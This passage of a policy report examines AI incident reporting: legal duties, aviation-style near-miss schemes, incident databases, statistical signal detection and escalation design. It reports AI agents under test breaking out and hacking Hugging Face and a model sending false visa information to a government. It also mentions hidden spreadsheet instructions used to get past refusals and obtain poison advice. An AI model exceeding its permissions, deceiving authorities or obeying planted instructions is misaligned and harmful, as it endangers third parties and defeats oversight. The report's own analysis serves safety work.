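Neely thinks each side was candid because it knew the other would publish. That is plausible, and it suggests that much depends on the affected party noticing. The prospect of the other side publishing is also a limited substitute for law. Epoch AI studies AI and had good reason to write a report, but the owner of a small wiki might just delete the posts.

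### Did OpenAI have to report it?

California officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara. The only category that might fit covers models that deceive their developer, but it excludes tests designed to provoke the deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill, so someone could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. They would still have to prove the deception and a material rise in catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met California's threshold, or would meet the thresholds in similar laws in New York and Illinois.

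In the EU, OpenAI notified the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. This is consistent with the earlier complaint that the EU learned of the break-in from a blog post, if the notification came after the post. The Commission's non-binding guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is debatable whether the Hugging Face breach did enough harm to count as one under the AI Act.

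OpenAI has also signed the Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The argument that it had to report is therefore stronger under the Code than under the Act alone, although the doubt about models still in testing remains.

US federal law offers little more. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that public companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding it matters to investors, and that every state has rules on leaks of personal data. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if there was no leak and no customer was injured.

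All this argument is about harm that has already happened. A report in late May, when OpenAI's staff first saw agents getting onto the internet, would have been more useful for early warning, but none of these rules clearly requires one.

### How aviation collects near misses

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

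The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. It soon accepted that pilots would hesitate to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it handed the programme to NASA, which knows about aircraft but can't punish pilots. NASA runs it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot who makes a mistake can send NASA a report. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may call the pilot with questions. NASA then removes the pilot's name and returns the identifying part of the form as proof of filing. If the FAA later learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation. But it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot filed within ten days, did not act deliberately and had no violation in the previous five years. None of these protections apply to accidents or crimes.

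NASA sends alerts to whoever can fix a hazard, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer, and publishes a monthly newsletter and a searchable database. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since it began. This volume is good evidence that people trust the system, but much weaker evidence of how many crashes it has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades.

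*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies of reporting in safety-critical industries and counts near misses as incidents. It breaks a reporting system down into seven design choices. The right-hand column below lists a possible option for each in a system for AI.

| Choice | Aviation system | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Learning |
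| Who sends and receives reports | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report to NASA | Staff at labs, evaluators and affected companies report to a body that can't fine them |
| Type of incident | Any hazard or error in air travel | Models exceeding their permissions, and safeguards that fail |
| Level of harm | Near misses and hazards | Near misses, with serious harm left to the legal duties |
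| Enforcement | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | NASA removes names | The recipient removes names and, where possible, companies |
| What happens afterwards | Alerts, newsletter and database | Alerts to every lab with a similar model |

Anonymity is the hardest part of the aviation reporting system to copy. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots, but perhaps a dozen companies have models this capable, so a description of the test environment could identify the company. The aviation system also protects individuals, whereas a lab's lawyers worry about the company. An AI version could still be very useful to an on-call engineer who decided that a test could continue and wants others to learn from that decision.

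### The case for near misses and safe harbours

GovAI's brief argues that governments should make near-miss reporting compulsory, including for incidents during training, testing and internal use. The 2026 cases support this fairly well, since most happened during tests and caused little lasting harm. The visa applications injured nobody, but they showed that a model under test could send false information to a government. Other labs would want to know about this case if their own tests had the same fault.

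Kara also wants independent investigations of serious cases. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to examine the Hugging Face incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That excluded the warning signs of May and June and the days when Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it. A company that chooses the dates can keep the most awkward questions out of an investigation, even unintentionally.

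Other recommendations in the brief deal with problems that the volunteers and Hugging Face ran into. The brief recommends making agents easier to trace to the company running them and requiring developers to preserve specified records. Developers should also plan their fixes, and someone should check that they carry them out and share the lessons.

GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. These would protect a lab from a regulator, whereas Longpre and colleagues want to protect researchers from labs. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, supports liability protection for companies that take part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests a kind of bond that developers pay in advance and get back in stages as long as they take part in good faith.

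### Liability, bad reports and leaks

Labs have reason to worry about legal trouble. Axios reports that after the Hugging Face incident, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and other states asked it to preserve documents. A lawyer at another lab might conclude that saying little is safer.

A safe harbour could let a careless company avoid a penalty by reporting itself. Regulators could limit this as the aviation rules do, by excluding deliberate acts and serious harm and by setting a short deadline. Under a limit of ten days from discovery, Anthropic's notice to the State Department would have been borderline, and OpenAI's notice to Australia would have been far too late. The safe harbour could also protect a company only from the regulator, leaving victims free to sue.

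Poor reports are a growing burden now that anyone can have a chatbot write a convincing one. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, announced the end of its bug bounty after a flood of worthless AI-written submissions. Suppose a lab gets 1,000 reports a month, each takes half an hour to check, and 5% are real. It then spends 500 hours finding 50 problems, or ten hours per problem. That would be time well spent if the problem is a flaw that helps poisoners, but far too long for a spelling mistake. Asking for an exact prompt and a count of attempts should deter some of the worst reports, and the lab can have software rerun the prompt before anyone reads further. Offering cash rewards only for chosen targets removes one motive for sending worthless reports, though it may also drive away some good researchers.

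Whenever several people know about an unfixed flaw, there is a danger that it will leak. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. News of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). By 26 October, attackers had successfully attacked a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026).

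Sending every report to every lab makes leaks more likely. If each lab has a 2% chance of leaking a flaw before the repair is ready, sending the report to twelve labs raises the chance of a leak to about 22%. But if all twelve labs' models have the flaw, telling only one lab leaves the other eleven exposed. A coordinator could send each lab a short test that shows whether its model is vulnerable, and give the full method only to labs whose models fail. Each of those labs should have a crude filter ready to switch on from the day it learns of the flaw, because the flaw may become public before the repair is ready.

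## Finding patterns in incident records

An outsider's report covers one fault. To find out whether similar problems keep happening elsewhere, a lab can search public collections of AI incidents, which now hold thousands of records. These collections are useful for finding cases but much less useful for judging whether a danger is growing, because nobody knows how often people use each system or how many harms go unrecorded.

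### The four main collections

Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

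The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is almost entirely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles into events, then language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keep those that describe harm (incidents) or plausible future harm (hazards). The OECD does not verify the articles. Its page lists the number of items kept each day as about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

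AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that AIAAIC takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication.

The fourth collection, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, uses a language model to label AIID's records by cause, type of risk and severity (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *How is AI harming us?*). It adds no incidents of its own, so a lab that finds the same case in AIID and in the tracker has only one source for it.

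AIID's incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,600 items in mid-September.

| Collection | What it counts | Who decides | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part | Human editors | About 1,600 (July 2026) |
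| AIM | Harm and plausible future harm in the news | Language models | About 17,600 (September 2026) |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Human editors | 905 (May 2024) |
| MIT tracker | AIID's incidents, with new labels | A language model, with spot checks | 1,600 (2026) |

AIM is so much larger partly because it includes hazards, which made up 5,312 of the 14,530 items in an earlier count from *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

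### How one event gets two counts

The table below takes three news stories from AIM's list for mid-September 2026 and applies the rules in Atherton and McGregor's guide to them.

| News story | In AIM | Under AIID's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers show that AI tools can exploit a flaw in Georgia's voting equipment to match voters to their ballots | One incident | An "issue", which editors keep apart from incidents, because nobody had used the flaw to do harm |
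| Iowa distributes money from a settlement with Meta over harm to teenagers | One incident | At most, a later report on an older case |
| The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI call for slower AI development | Two hazards, both dated 12 September | Not an incident, because no harmful event took place |

A database can also record one event as two when news about it keeps appearing. In March 2026, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. If a regulator opened an investigation a month later, AIID's editors would add the news to the existing record. AIM, by contrast, collects articles on an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event.

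Under these rules, the university paper on hidden spreadsheet instructions would be an issue in AIID rather than an incident, and AIM would include it only if a news outlet covered it. If someone used the trick to get a poison recipe and reported it to the lab, that probably wouldn't count as an AIID incident either, because the guide counts near harm only when something outside the system, such as an alert bank clerk, stops a harmful chain of events. A lab that wants to find flaws as well as injuries should search the issues too.

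### Why a rising count is not a rising risk

AIID had 657 incidents in May 2024, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, and about two and a half times as many by July 2026. It is tempting to conclude that AI became more dangerous over those two years, but the count is the product of three numbers:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

The database supplies only the number on the left. Suppose a chatbot has 20 recorded incidents in one year and 40 in the next. Any of these second years would fit:

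| | Year 1 | Year 2, more use | Year 2, more reporting | Year 2, worse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 40 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Harms per million conversations | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Total harms | 200 | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| Share recorded | 10% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

In two of the three cases, the chatbot became half as likely to cause harm in a given conversation, while recorded incidents doubled. In the first of these, the public was still worse off because twice as many people were harmed. A regulator planning support for victims needs the total number of incidents, while a lab deciding whether its last fix worked needs the rate per conversation.

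The share of harms that gets recorded changes. Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of those to the database. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that when anyone can download and run a model, even its developer may see none of the harms.

Editors' work also changes the count. Between May and July 2026, AIID added 148 incidents, 25 of them in a category for political influence operations. Fourteen of those 25 concerned Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that reports of fake election videos there had prompted a search through past local press coverage. The search preserved cases that the international press had largely ignored, but a chart by country would show an alarming surge. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland from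 2021, which a chart by date of entry would place five years too late.

One way to partly correct for growing press interest in AI is to divide the number of incidents by the number of news stories about AI. According to the OECD's monitor, incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, while according to an OECD talk, the share is stable and the number of incidents is rising. But the number of news stories is a poor measure of how much AI is used. If newspapers doubled their coverage of AI companies' stock prices, the share of incidents would fall without AI becoming any safer.

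### Phases instead of rates

Public-health agencies have long worked with late and incomplete figures. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they often didn't know how many people had the virus, but they could tell whether an outbreak was emerging, accelerating or declining, and respond accordingly. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI by defining six phases that a type of incident can be in.

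| Phase | What it means | Statistical rule for a month |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded a case, perhaps because nobody looked | No incidents |
| Rare occurrence | Scattered cases without sustained growth | Low and rising |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Cases grow faster than use, and no controls work yet | Rising, at any level |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Cases settle at a high rate | High and not rising |
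| Endemic, mitigated | Cases continue, but are less frequent and less severe | Middling and not rising |
| Rare, mitigated | Cases are few and mild because controls work | Low and not rising |

A harm can also move backwards, for example from mitigated to unmitigated when attackers get around a filter. Abraham and colleagues suggest that regulators simply keep watching harms in the first two phases and send investigators when a harm is expanding rapidly or is endemic and unmitigated.

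Before assigning a phase, they correct the incident counts by estimating how many recent incidents have yet to be reported, dividing by some measure of use, and adjusting for public attention. They then use statistical models to look for changes in the level of risk. The output includes a table showing the probability of moving from one phase to another. In a hypothetical example, a harm that is now rare has a 65% chance of staying rare and a 30% chance of expanding rapidly.

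Abraham and colleagues concluded that statistics alone were inadequate. They recommended that a panel of people who know the technology declare the phase, using the incident records and charts as evidence. A declaration needs care because others will repeat it. When an AIID blog post called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model", *The Guardian* ran a story four days later whose headline attributed the finding to a "study".

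### Testing the method on self-driving cars

Self-driving cars offered a rare chance to check the method, because companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these official records with AIID, where they found 75 self-driving incidents between July 2014 and February 2025.

The two sources barely matched. In the period they both covered, AIID had at most four incidents a month, while the state's record had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly figures was only 0.12. The phase rules, applied to each source separately, gave matching results in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. A method for detecting sudden changes found five in the state's record and three in AIID, with only two in common.

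Some of the mismatch may come from what each source covers. The AIID series seems to include crashes outside California and crashes involving Teslas with a supervising driver, neither of which belongs in the state's figures. The phase rules are also crude with so few incidents. A month with a low but rising count fits both rare occurrence and rapid expansion, and one crash after two quiet months is enough to count as a rising trend. No month in the AIID series counted as rare in either sense.

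The researchers used the mileage figures to calculate incidents per million miles for December 2020 to November 2024. The monthly number of incidents was flat, while the rate per million miles drifted down. They conclude that growth in driving, not worsening safety, accounts for the number of incidents. That may be right, but a drift of this size would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time.

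Next, they asked what an expert could learn from AIID without the official figures. They excluded Teslas, focused on California and assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so risk would mostly depend on mileage. They picked out three turning points from the individual reports: Waymo's earliest recorded incident in February 2016, a June 2022 incident that revealed Cruise's expansion in California, and an October 2023 incident after which Cruise left the market. They say this analysis identified two of the most important shifts in the official record.

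This is encouraging, but the researchers made the judgement themselves after analysing the official record, and they knew what had happened to Cruise, so it wasn't a trial of an expert panel. A fairer test would give the AIID records to several specialists who hadn't seen the state's figures and ask each to name the turning points separately.

### Deepfakes, where nobody knows the mileage

Deepfakes are fake images, recordings or videos of real people. No authority counts them or knows how many people make them. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 AIID incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. As a proxy for use, they counted the stars on eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site where programmers can bookmark a project with a star. They halved the weight of each star every two years and used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for public attention.

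Recorded incidents stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023, but the adjusted level of risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. If the adjusted figures are right, they would have given about a year more warning than the raw count, but the researchers only worked this out afterwards.

The result held when the researchers varied the stars' half-life and other settings. These checks don't test whether stars are a good measure of use. A fraudster who pays for a commercial voice-cloning service leaves no star on GitHub. Also, when old stars lose weight faster than new ones arrive, the adjusted risk rises even if fraud stays the same. Abraham and colleagues link the jump to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023.

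The choice of phase also depended on judgement. The full six-phase rules put the period after March 2022 in the endemic and mitigated phase. The researchers changed this to unmitigated because nobody had shown that any outside measure had lastingly reduced the risk. That is a sensible use of expertise, but it means a regulator should ask for the panel's reasons as well as the phase it chose.

Comparing self-driving car and deepfake incidents helps show who can act on a warning. Uber suspended its self-driving operations after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, but nobody can withdraw a free deepfake tool that people have copied thousands of times. Abraham and colleagues found that their risk measure fell markedly after TikTok introduced a deepfake policy in August 2020, but found no similar fall after later international declarations and laws. This is only weak evidence that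 platform rules work better, because there were few incidents in 2020.

### A test from drug safety

Drug regulators also lack a reliable denominator, since they may not know how many people took a drug. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, but many cases go unreported. Analysts therefore often start by checking whether one side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports on a drug.

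A lab could ask the same question about harms from its model. Suppose a database has 4,000 incidents, 200 of which involve the lab's model, and the lab is worried about the model's advice about poisons.

| | Poison advice | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's model | a = 12 | b = 188 | 200 |
| All other AI systems | c = 40 | d = 3,760 | 3,800 |

The proportional reporting ratio compares the two shares:

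[a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (12/200) / (40/3,800) = 6% / 1.05% ≈ 5.7

The share of incidents that involve poison advice is 5.7 times as high for this model as for other systems. The counts are small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 3.0 to 10.7.

The usual cut-offs come from a 2001 paper by Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Susan Davis. Under these cut-offs, a combination is a possible signal if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the chi-squared value is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what one would expect if every system had the same mix of harms, which for the lab's model would be 200 × 52 ÷ 4,000 = 2.6 poison cases. The model has 12, which gives a chi-squared of about 32 with the usual correction for small numbers, so the example easily passes all three tests.

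This method is useful for AI because the lab doesn't need to know how many people use each model. If its model becomes twice as popular, a and b should both double, and the share stays at 6%. The same is true if more incidents of every kind are discovered. But a high ratio shows only that the mix of harms is unusual, and the model may still be safer than others.

### What breaks when the incidents involve AI

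Small changes to the invented data can make the cluster disappear or look twice as bad, even though the model gives no more poison advice than before.

| Change to the data | Shares compared | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12/200 and 40/3,800 | 5.7 |
| The press runs 400 stories about other harms from the model | 12/600 and 40/3,800 | 1.9 |
| The 12 poison records turn out to describe three events | 3/191 and 40/3,800 | 1.5 |
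| The lab prevents 100 of the other harms | 12/100 and 40/3,800 | 11.4 |
| The lab compares its model only with other chatbots | 12/200 and 40/2,000 | 3.0 |

Press attention can raise or lower the ratio. Many stories about a model's other faults lower it and hide the poison cases, as in the second row. A famous poisoning raises it, because reporters will look for more cases involving the same chatbot and may ignore similar ones involving its rivals. Drug regulators have this problem too, but AI databases depend much more heavily on the news, while drug regulators also hear from doctors, who report many side effects that newspapers would not cover.

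A cluster may contain only a few cases, so duplicates can distort it. AIM's four-day limit can split one long-running story into several records. AIID can attach many reports to one incident, so the lab has to count incidents rather than reports. The self-driving study had 565 reports for 75 incidents, or about 7.5 per incident, while the deepfake study had fewer than four per incident. Counting reports would therefore make the ratio of car crashes to deepfakes look about twice as high as it is in the database.

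Model names cause a different problem, because a lab can change a model without renaming it, while a pill sold under one name normally has the same active ingredient every year. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically the same as one with that name in 2026. If the lab repaired its model in June, cases from before June are weak evidence about the present version. But if it splits the 12 cases evenly across six versions, each has only two, which is below the minimum of three. Editors sometimes merge two names for the same company or product, which changes the counts without any new incident. Many records don't name a model at all. The victim of a cloned voice, for example, rarely knows which software made it.

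The lack of common categories affects all four cells of the table. AIID hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of them to the whole database. The MIT tracker's automatic labels are the obvious substitute. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently labelled ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewers then discussed the incidents and settled on shared labels. Several language models matched these labels at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other before the discussion.

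The models did worse at assigning the EU AI Act's risk levels, where four of the eight agreed with the reviewers less than chance would predict. After the team clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five classification schemes. But the team developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so only a test on new incidents can show how well they work.

Even if every incident is labeled correctly, the lab still has to decide which systems to compare. Robotaxis don't give advice about poisons, so including many car crashes makes any chatbot's share of poison cases look high. In the last row of the table, the lab removes 1,800 incidents that involve cars and other systems that don't give advice, and the ratio falls from 5.7 to 3.0. Sometimes the lab will want to compare systems by how they fail instead. *The Agent Incident Registry (2026)* requires details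 of how an AI agent failed, which the four main collections either make optional or don't explicitly record.

A lab that tests every combination of system and type of harm will also find clusters that are due to luck. With 50 systems and 24 types of harm, it would test 1,200 combinations, and around 27 of them could exceed the chi-squared cut-off by chance. The three-case minimum would remove many of these, but it would probably remove some real early signs as well.

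It is unclear whether anyone has published this test on AI incidents. Abraham and colleagues borrowed several methods from disease surveillance but don't list the proportional reporting ratio among them. An OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, comes fairly close. It sorts AIM's items into 14 themes and tracks whether each theme's share of coverage is increasing, intermittent or declining. However, it compares themes over time and doesn't look for harms that are unusually common with one model.

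The ratio is still worth calculating, because it takes only minutes and gives the lab a reason to read 12 particular records. Before reading them, the lab should merge duplicates, limit the comparison to similar systems and repeat the calculation without the most heavily reported case. It should then check whether the 12 people used the same version and got past the model's refusals in the same way, and whether any of them had uploaded a spreadsheet. Three cases that share an unusual method would be a better reason to test the model than a ratio of 5.7.

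## Sorting signals and getting them acted on

A lab that follows research, experts, outsiders' reports and incident records will receive far more items than it can investigate. Suppose 2,000 arrive in a month, and ten of them warn of a danger that matters. A first screen, based on titles and summaries, catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,990. An engineer then spends half an hour on each flagged item, and keeps 80% of the real warnings among them and 10% of the rest.

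| Stage | Items left | Real warnings | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% |
| After the first screen | About 108 | 9 | 8% |
| After the second check | About 17 | About 7 | 42% |

Eleven out of twelve items that pass the first screen are false alarms, even though the screen sounds accurate, because harmless items outnumber dangerous ones by 199 to one. The second check reduces the number of items to what the lab can handle. Together, the two stages miss about three of the ten real warnings, nearly two of them at the second check.

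A lab that wants to lose fewer warnings could loosen either stage.

| Change | Items to check | Items to investigate | Real warnings among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 108 | 17 | 7.2 |
| First screen catches 98% but flags 15% of the rest | 308 | 38 | 7.8 |
| Second check keeps 95% but also 20% of the rest | 108 | 28 | 8.6 |

Loosening the first screen nearly triples the amount of checking and catches less than one additional real warning a month. Loosening the second check catches more than one additional real warning a month but requires eleven extra investigations.

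These figures probably overstate the team's performance, since the faintest and earliest warnings are the easiest to miss. The team also can't easily find out how many it misses. The first screen drops about 1,890 items a month, including one real warning, so checking a random sample of 100 has only a 5% chance of finding it. It is quicker to take 20 old items that turned out to matter, change their dates, slip them into the incoming items and count how many get through.

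### When an item is worth investigating

Let p be the probability that an item is real, B the benefit of acting on it early, and C the cost of investigating it. The lab pays C whatever it finds and gains B only if the item is real, so the expected value of investigating is

p × B − C

The lab should therefore investigate when p × B > C, that is, when p > C ÷ B.

Suppose an investigation takes two days and costs $3,000, and early action on a real danger saves $300,000 on average. An item is then worth investigating if the chance that it is real is above 1%. The second check is too strict by this standard, because it drops about 91 items a month and 2% of them are real. Investigating all 91 would cost about $274,000 and save about $540,000, although the lab would need nine more engineers to do it. If early action saved only $100,000, the threshold would be 3% and the lab would be right to drop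 them. A lab that can't hire should rank items by p × B ÷ C (the chance that the item is real, times the savings from early action, divided by the cost of investigating) and work down the list.

The benefit depends on whether managers act on the warnings. If they act on only one confirmed warning in five, the expected benefit falls by four-fifths and the threshold rises from 1% to 5%. The benefit also shrinks when repairs are slow, because a repair that takes eight weeks prevents little harm if the attacks start in three.

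All these inputs are guesses, so anyone who described a big enough catastrophe could justify taking two days of an engineer's time. Even a one-in-a-million chance of a trillion-dollar disaster has an expected cost of $1 million. The team can first spend an hour considering what a longer investigation might find. However terrible the catastrophe, the investigation has no benefit if no possible result would change a decision.

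### Tired readers

The percentages above assume that readers stay attentive. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Real warnings are even rarer in the lab's pile, so a reader who does well in a training exercise with many real warnings may do much worse in an ordinary week. Planted items help here too, because they make realistic warnings more common.

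Sidhu and colleagues warn that the volume of alerts already burdens the people who check AI companies' automatic monitors, and that catching incidents without overloading staff may get harder as systems grow. The best measurements come from other fields. In *Insights into the problem of alarm fatigue with physiologic monitor devices*, Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded more than 2.5 million alarms in five intensive care units over 31 days. They judged 88.8% of the 12,671 irregular-heartbeat alarms they examined to be false.

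*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Jessica Ancker and colleagues, 2017) examined how 112 primary care clinicians responded to software reminders. Acceptance dropped by 30% with each additional reminder in an appointment, and it fell further when more of the reminders were repeats. The study was observational, so some of the ignored reminders may have been less useful. The finding is still a good reason not to send a manager the same warning twice without new evidence.

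False alarms can be deadly outside hospitals too. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) compared American tornadoes in areas with different records of false warnings. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher when an area's false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher.

### Warnings that people received and did not believe

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of a failed warning. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages before the attack of 7 December 1941. Wohlstetter argued that the United States had plenty of relevant information, but that it was mixed with a mass of irrelevant and contradictory material and became easy to pick out only after the attack.

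Some warnings did reach Hawaii. Ten days before the attack, Washington told its Pacific commanders that war might be close. The army commander in Hawaii prepared for sabotage and parked the aircraft close together, which made them easier to guard but also easier to bomb. On the morning of the attack, two radar operators reported a large group of approaching planes. The officer on duty was expecting American bombers from California and told them not to worry. The operators did not say how many planes they thought they had seen, and the officer did not ask, though the number might have been enough to show him that these were not the bombers he expected.

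In *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987), Ariel Levite disputed Wohlstetter's account, arguing that the Americans had too little good information about an attack on Pearl Harbor. He contrasted this with the Battle of Midway six months later, when they had much better intelligence and used it. If Wohlstetter is right, a lab should spend more on sorting signals, whereas Levite's argument favours spending on better sources. Both can be true at once, as in the spreadsheet case, where the lab didn't follow the hobbyist's blog and its reader was tempted to dismiss the university paper.

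Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the crucial mistakes in intelligence failures usually come from the leaders who receive the analysis, less often from analysts, and seldom from those who collect the raw information. Betts also doubted that reorganisation could prevent this, since every procedure that makes leaders more responsive to warnings also makes them respond to more false ones.

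### Food safety: a network that discusses a few issues a year

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has had a legal duty to look for emerging risks since 2002. It counts a newly identified hazard as an emerging risk if significant exposure may occur, and a known hazard if there is unexpected new exposure or vulnerability to it. In 2010 it set up the Emerging Risks Exchange Network, in which experts from national food agencies share early signs of such risks.

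A member who notices a possible problem, such as a new toxin in shellfish, writes a short briefing note. The network then considers how new the problem is, how sound the evidence is, how soon harm might occur, how severe it would be and how many people it might affect. Members can drop the issue, keep watching it or recommend further work. EFSA's annual reports from the late 2010s list roughly one or two dozen possible issues a year, about as many as the invented lab investigates in a month. This is few enough for experts to discuss each one properly.

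EFSA's own working group reviewed the procedure in *Emerging risks identification on food and feed* (2018) and considered the systematic use of expert networks its main strength. But it found that the procedure mostly covered single issues over short to medium periods, had no consistent ranking, and did not make clear who was responsible for follow-up. EFSA also had no method for estimating how much risk the work had avoided, so although the network can show that it discusses plausible issues in an orderly way, it can't show that this makes anyone safer.

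### Canada's pandemic warning network

Canada created the Global Public Health Intelligence Network in the late 1990s. Its software searched thousands of news reports a day in several languages, and a small team of analysts decided which to flag to health officials in Canada and abroad. In November 2002, the network picked up early reports of the outbreak in southern China later named SARS.

*The Globe and Mail* reported in July 2020 that the network had issued more than 1,500 alerts in about a decade. According to the newspaper, the alerts stopped on 24 May 2019, seven months before COVID-19 appeared, after managers required senior approval for each one. The team kept writing daily reports for Canadian officials.

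Two official reviews in 2021 only partly supported the headlines about a silenced alarm. Canada's Auditor General confirmed that the network issued no alert about the new virus, although its daily reports linked to news of it. An independent panel led by Margaret Bloodworth, a former national security adviser, found that an analyst spotted the outbreak on the evening of 30 December 2019 and that the team promptly told senior management. ProMED, a public disease-reporting service, posted a notice the same night, so an alert from Canada would probably have gained other countries little time.

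The more damaging failure came afterwards. According to the Auditor General, the public health agency kept rating the risk to Canada as low until mid-March 2020, about eleven weeks after its analyst had noticed the outbreak. The agency's assessment method did not cover how the danger might develop if the virus spread around the world. An AI lab could make the same mistake by assessing only the harm a new attack has done so far.

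The approval rule was still a bad one, because a senior manager may look foolish for approving an alert that proves false, but few people will notice if an alert never goes out.

### Running a monitoring team

A monitoring team needs a named owner, because otherwise everyone can assume someone else has read a worrying paper. The chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter had a similar concern about the AI Office. The owner also needs a deputy to cover holidays.

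Miles and colleagues advise organisations to decide early whom the scanners report to, and whether to have an urgent channel alongside regular reports. Sidhu and colleagues describe severity levels as the usual way to route an alert, but note that AI has no standard set. A lab therefore has to write its own test for escalation. It could look like this:

| What the team finds | Who hears about it | Deadline |
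|---|---|---|
| An outside attack works on the lab's own model and could help someone kill | Head of safety, by phone | Same day |
| A condition that the lab said would undermine its safety case comes true | Whoever signed the safety case | Two working days |
| Two independent sources report a serious problem that the lab can't reproduce | The model's lead engineer | One week |
| One source reports something odd, and a test finds nothing | Nobody yet; the item goes in the log | Next look in three months |

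A warning that only reports a finding, such as "Researchers report attacks through spreadsheets," is easy to read and forget, so the sender should ask for a decision: "Please approve a filter on uploaded spreadsheets by Friday; it will block about 2% of harmless files." The recipient can agree, refuse with a written reason, or name the evidence they would need to decide. If the deadline passes without an answer, the warning goes to the next person up.

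The team leader should also be able to write directly to the chief executive or the board without a manager's approval, but should tell the manager at the same time. This would avoid the Canadian problem, and it would be a small burden if the leader did it only a few times a year.

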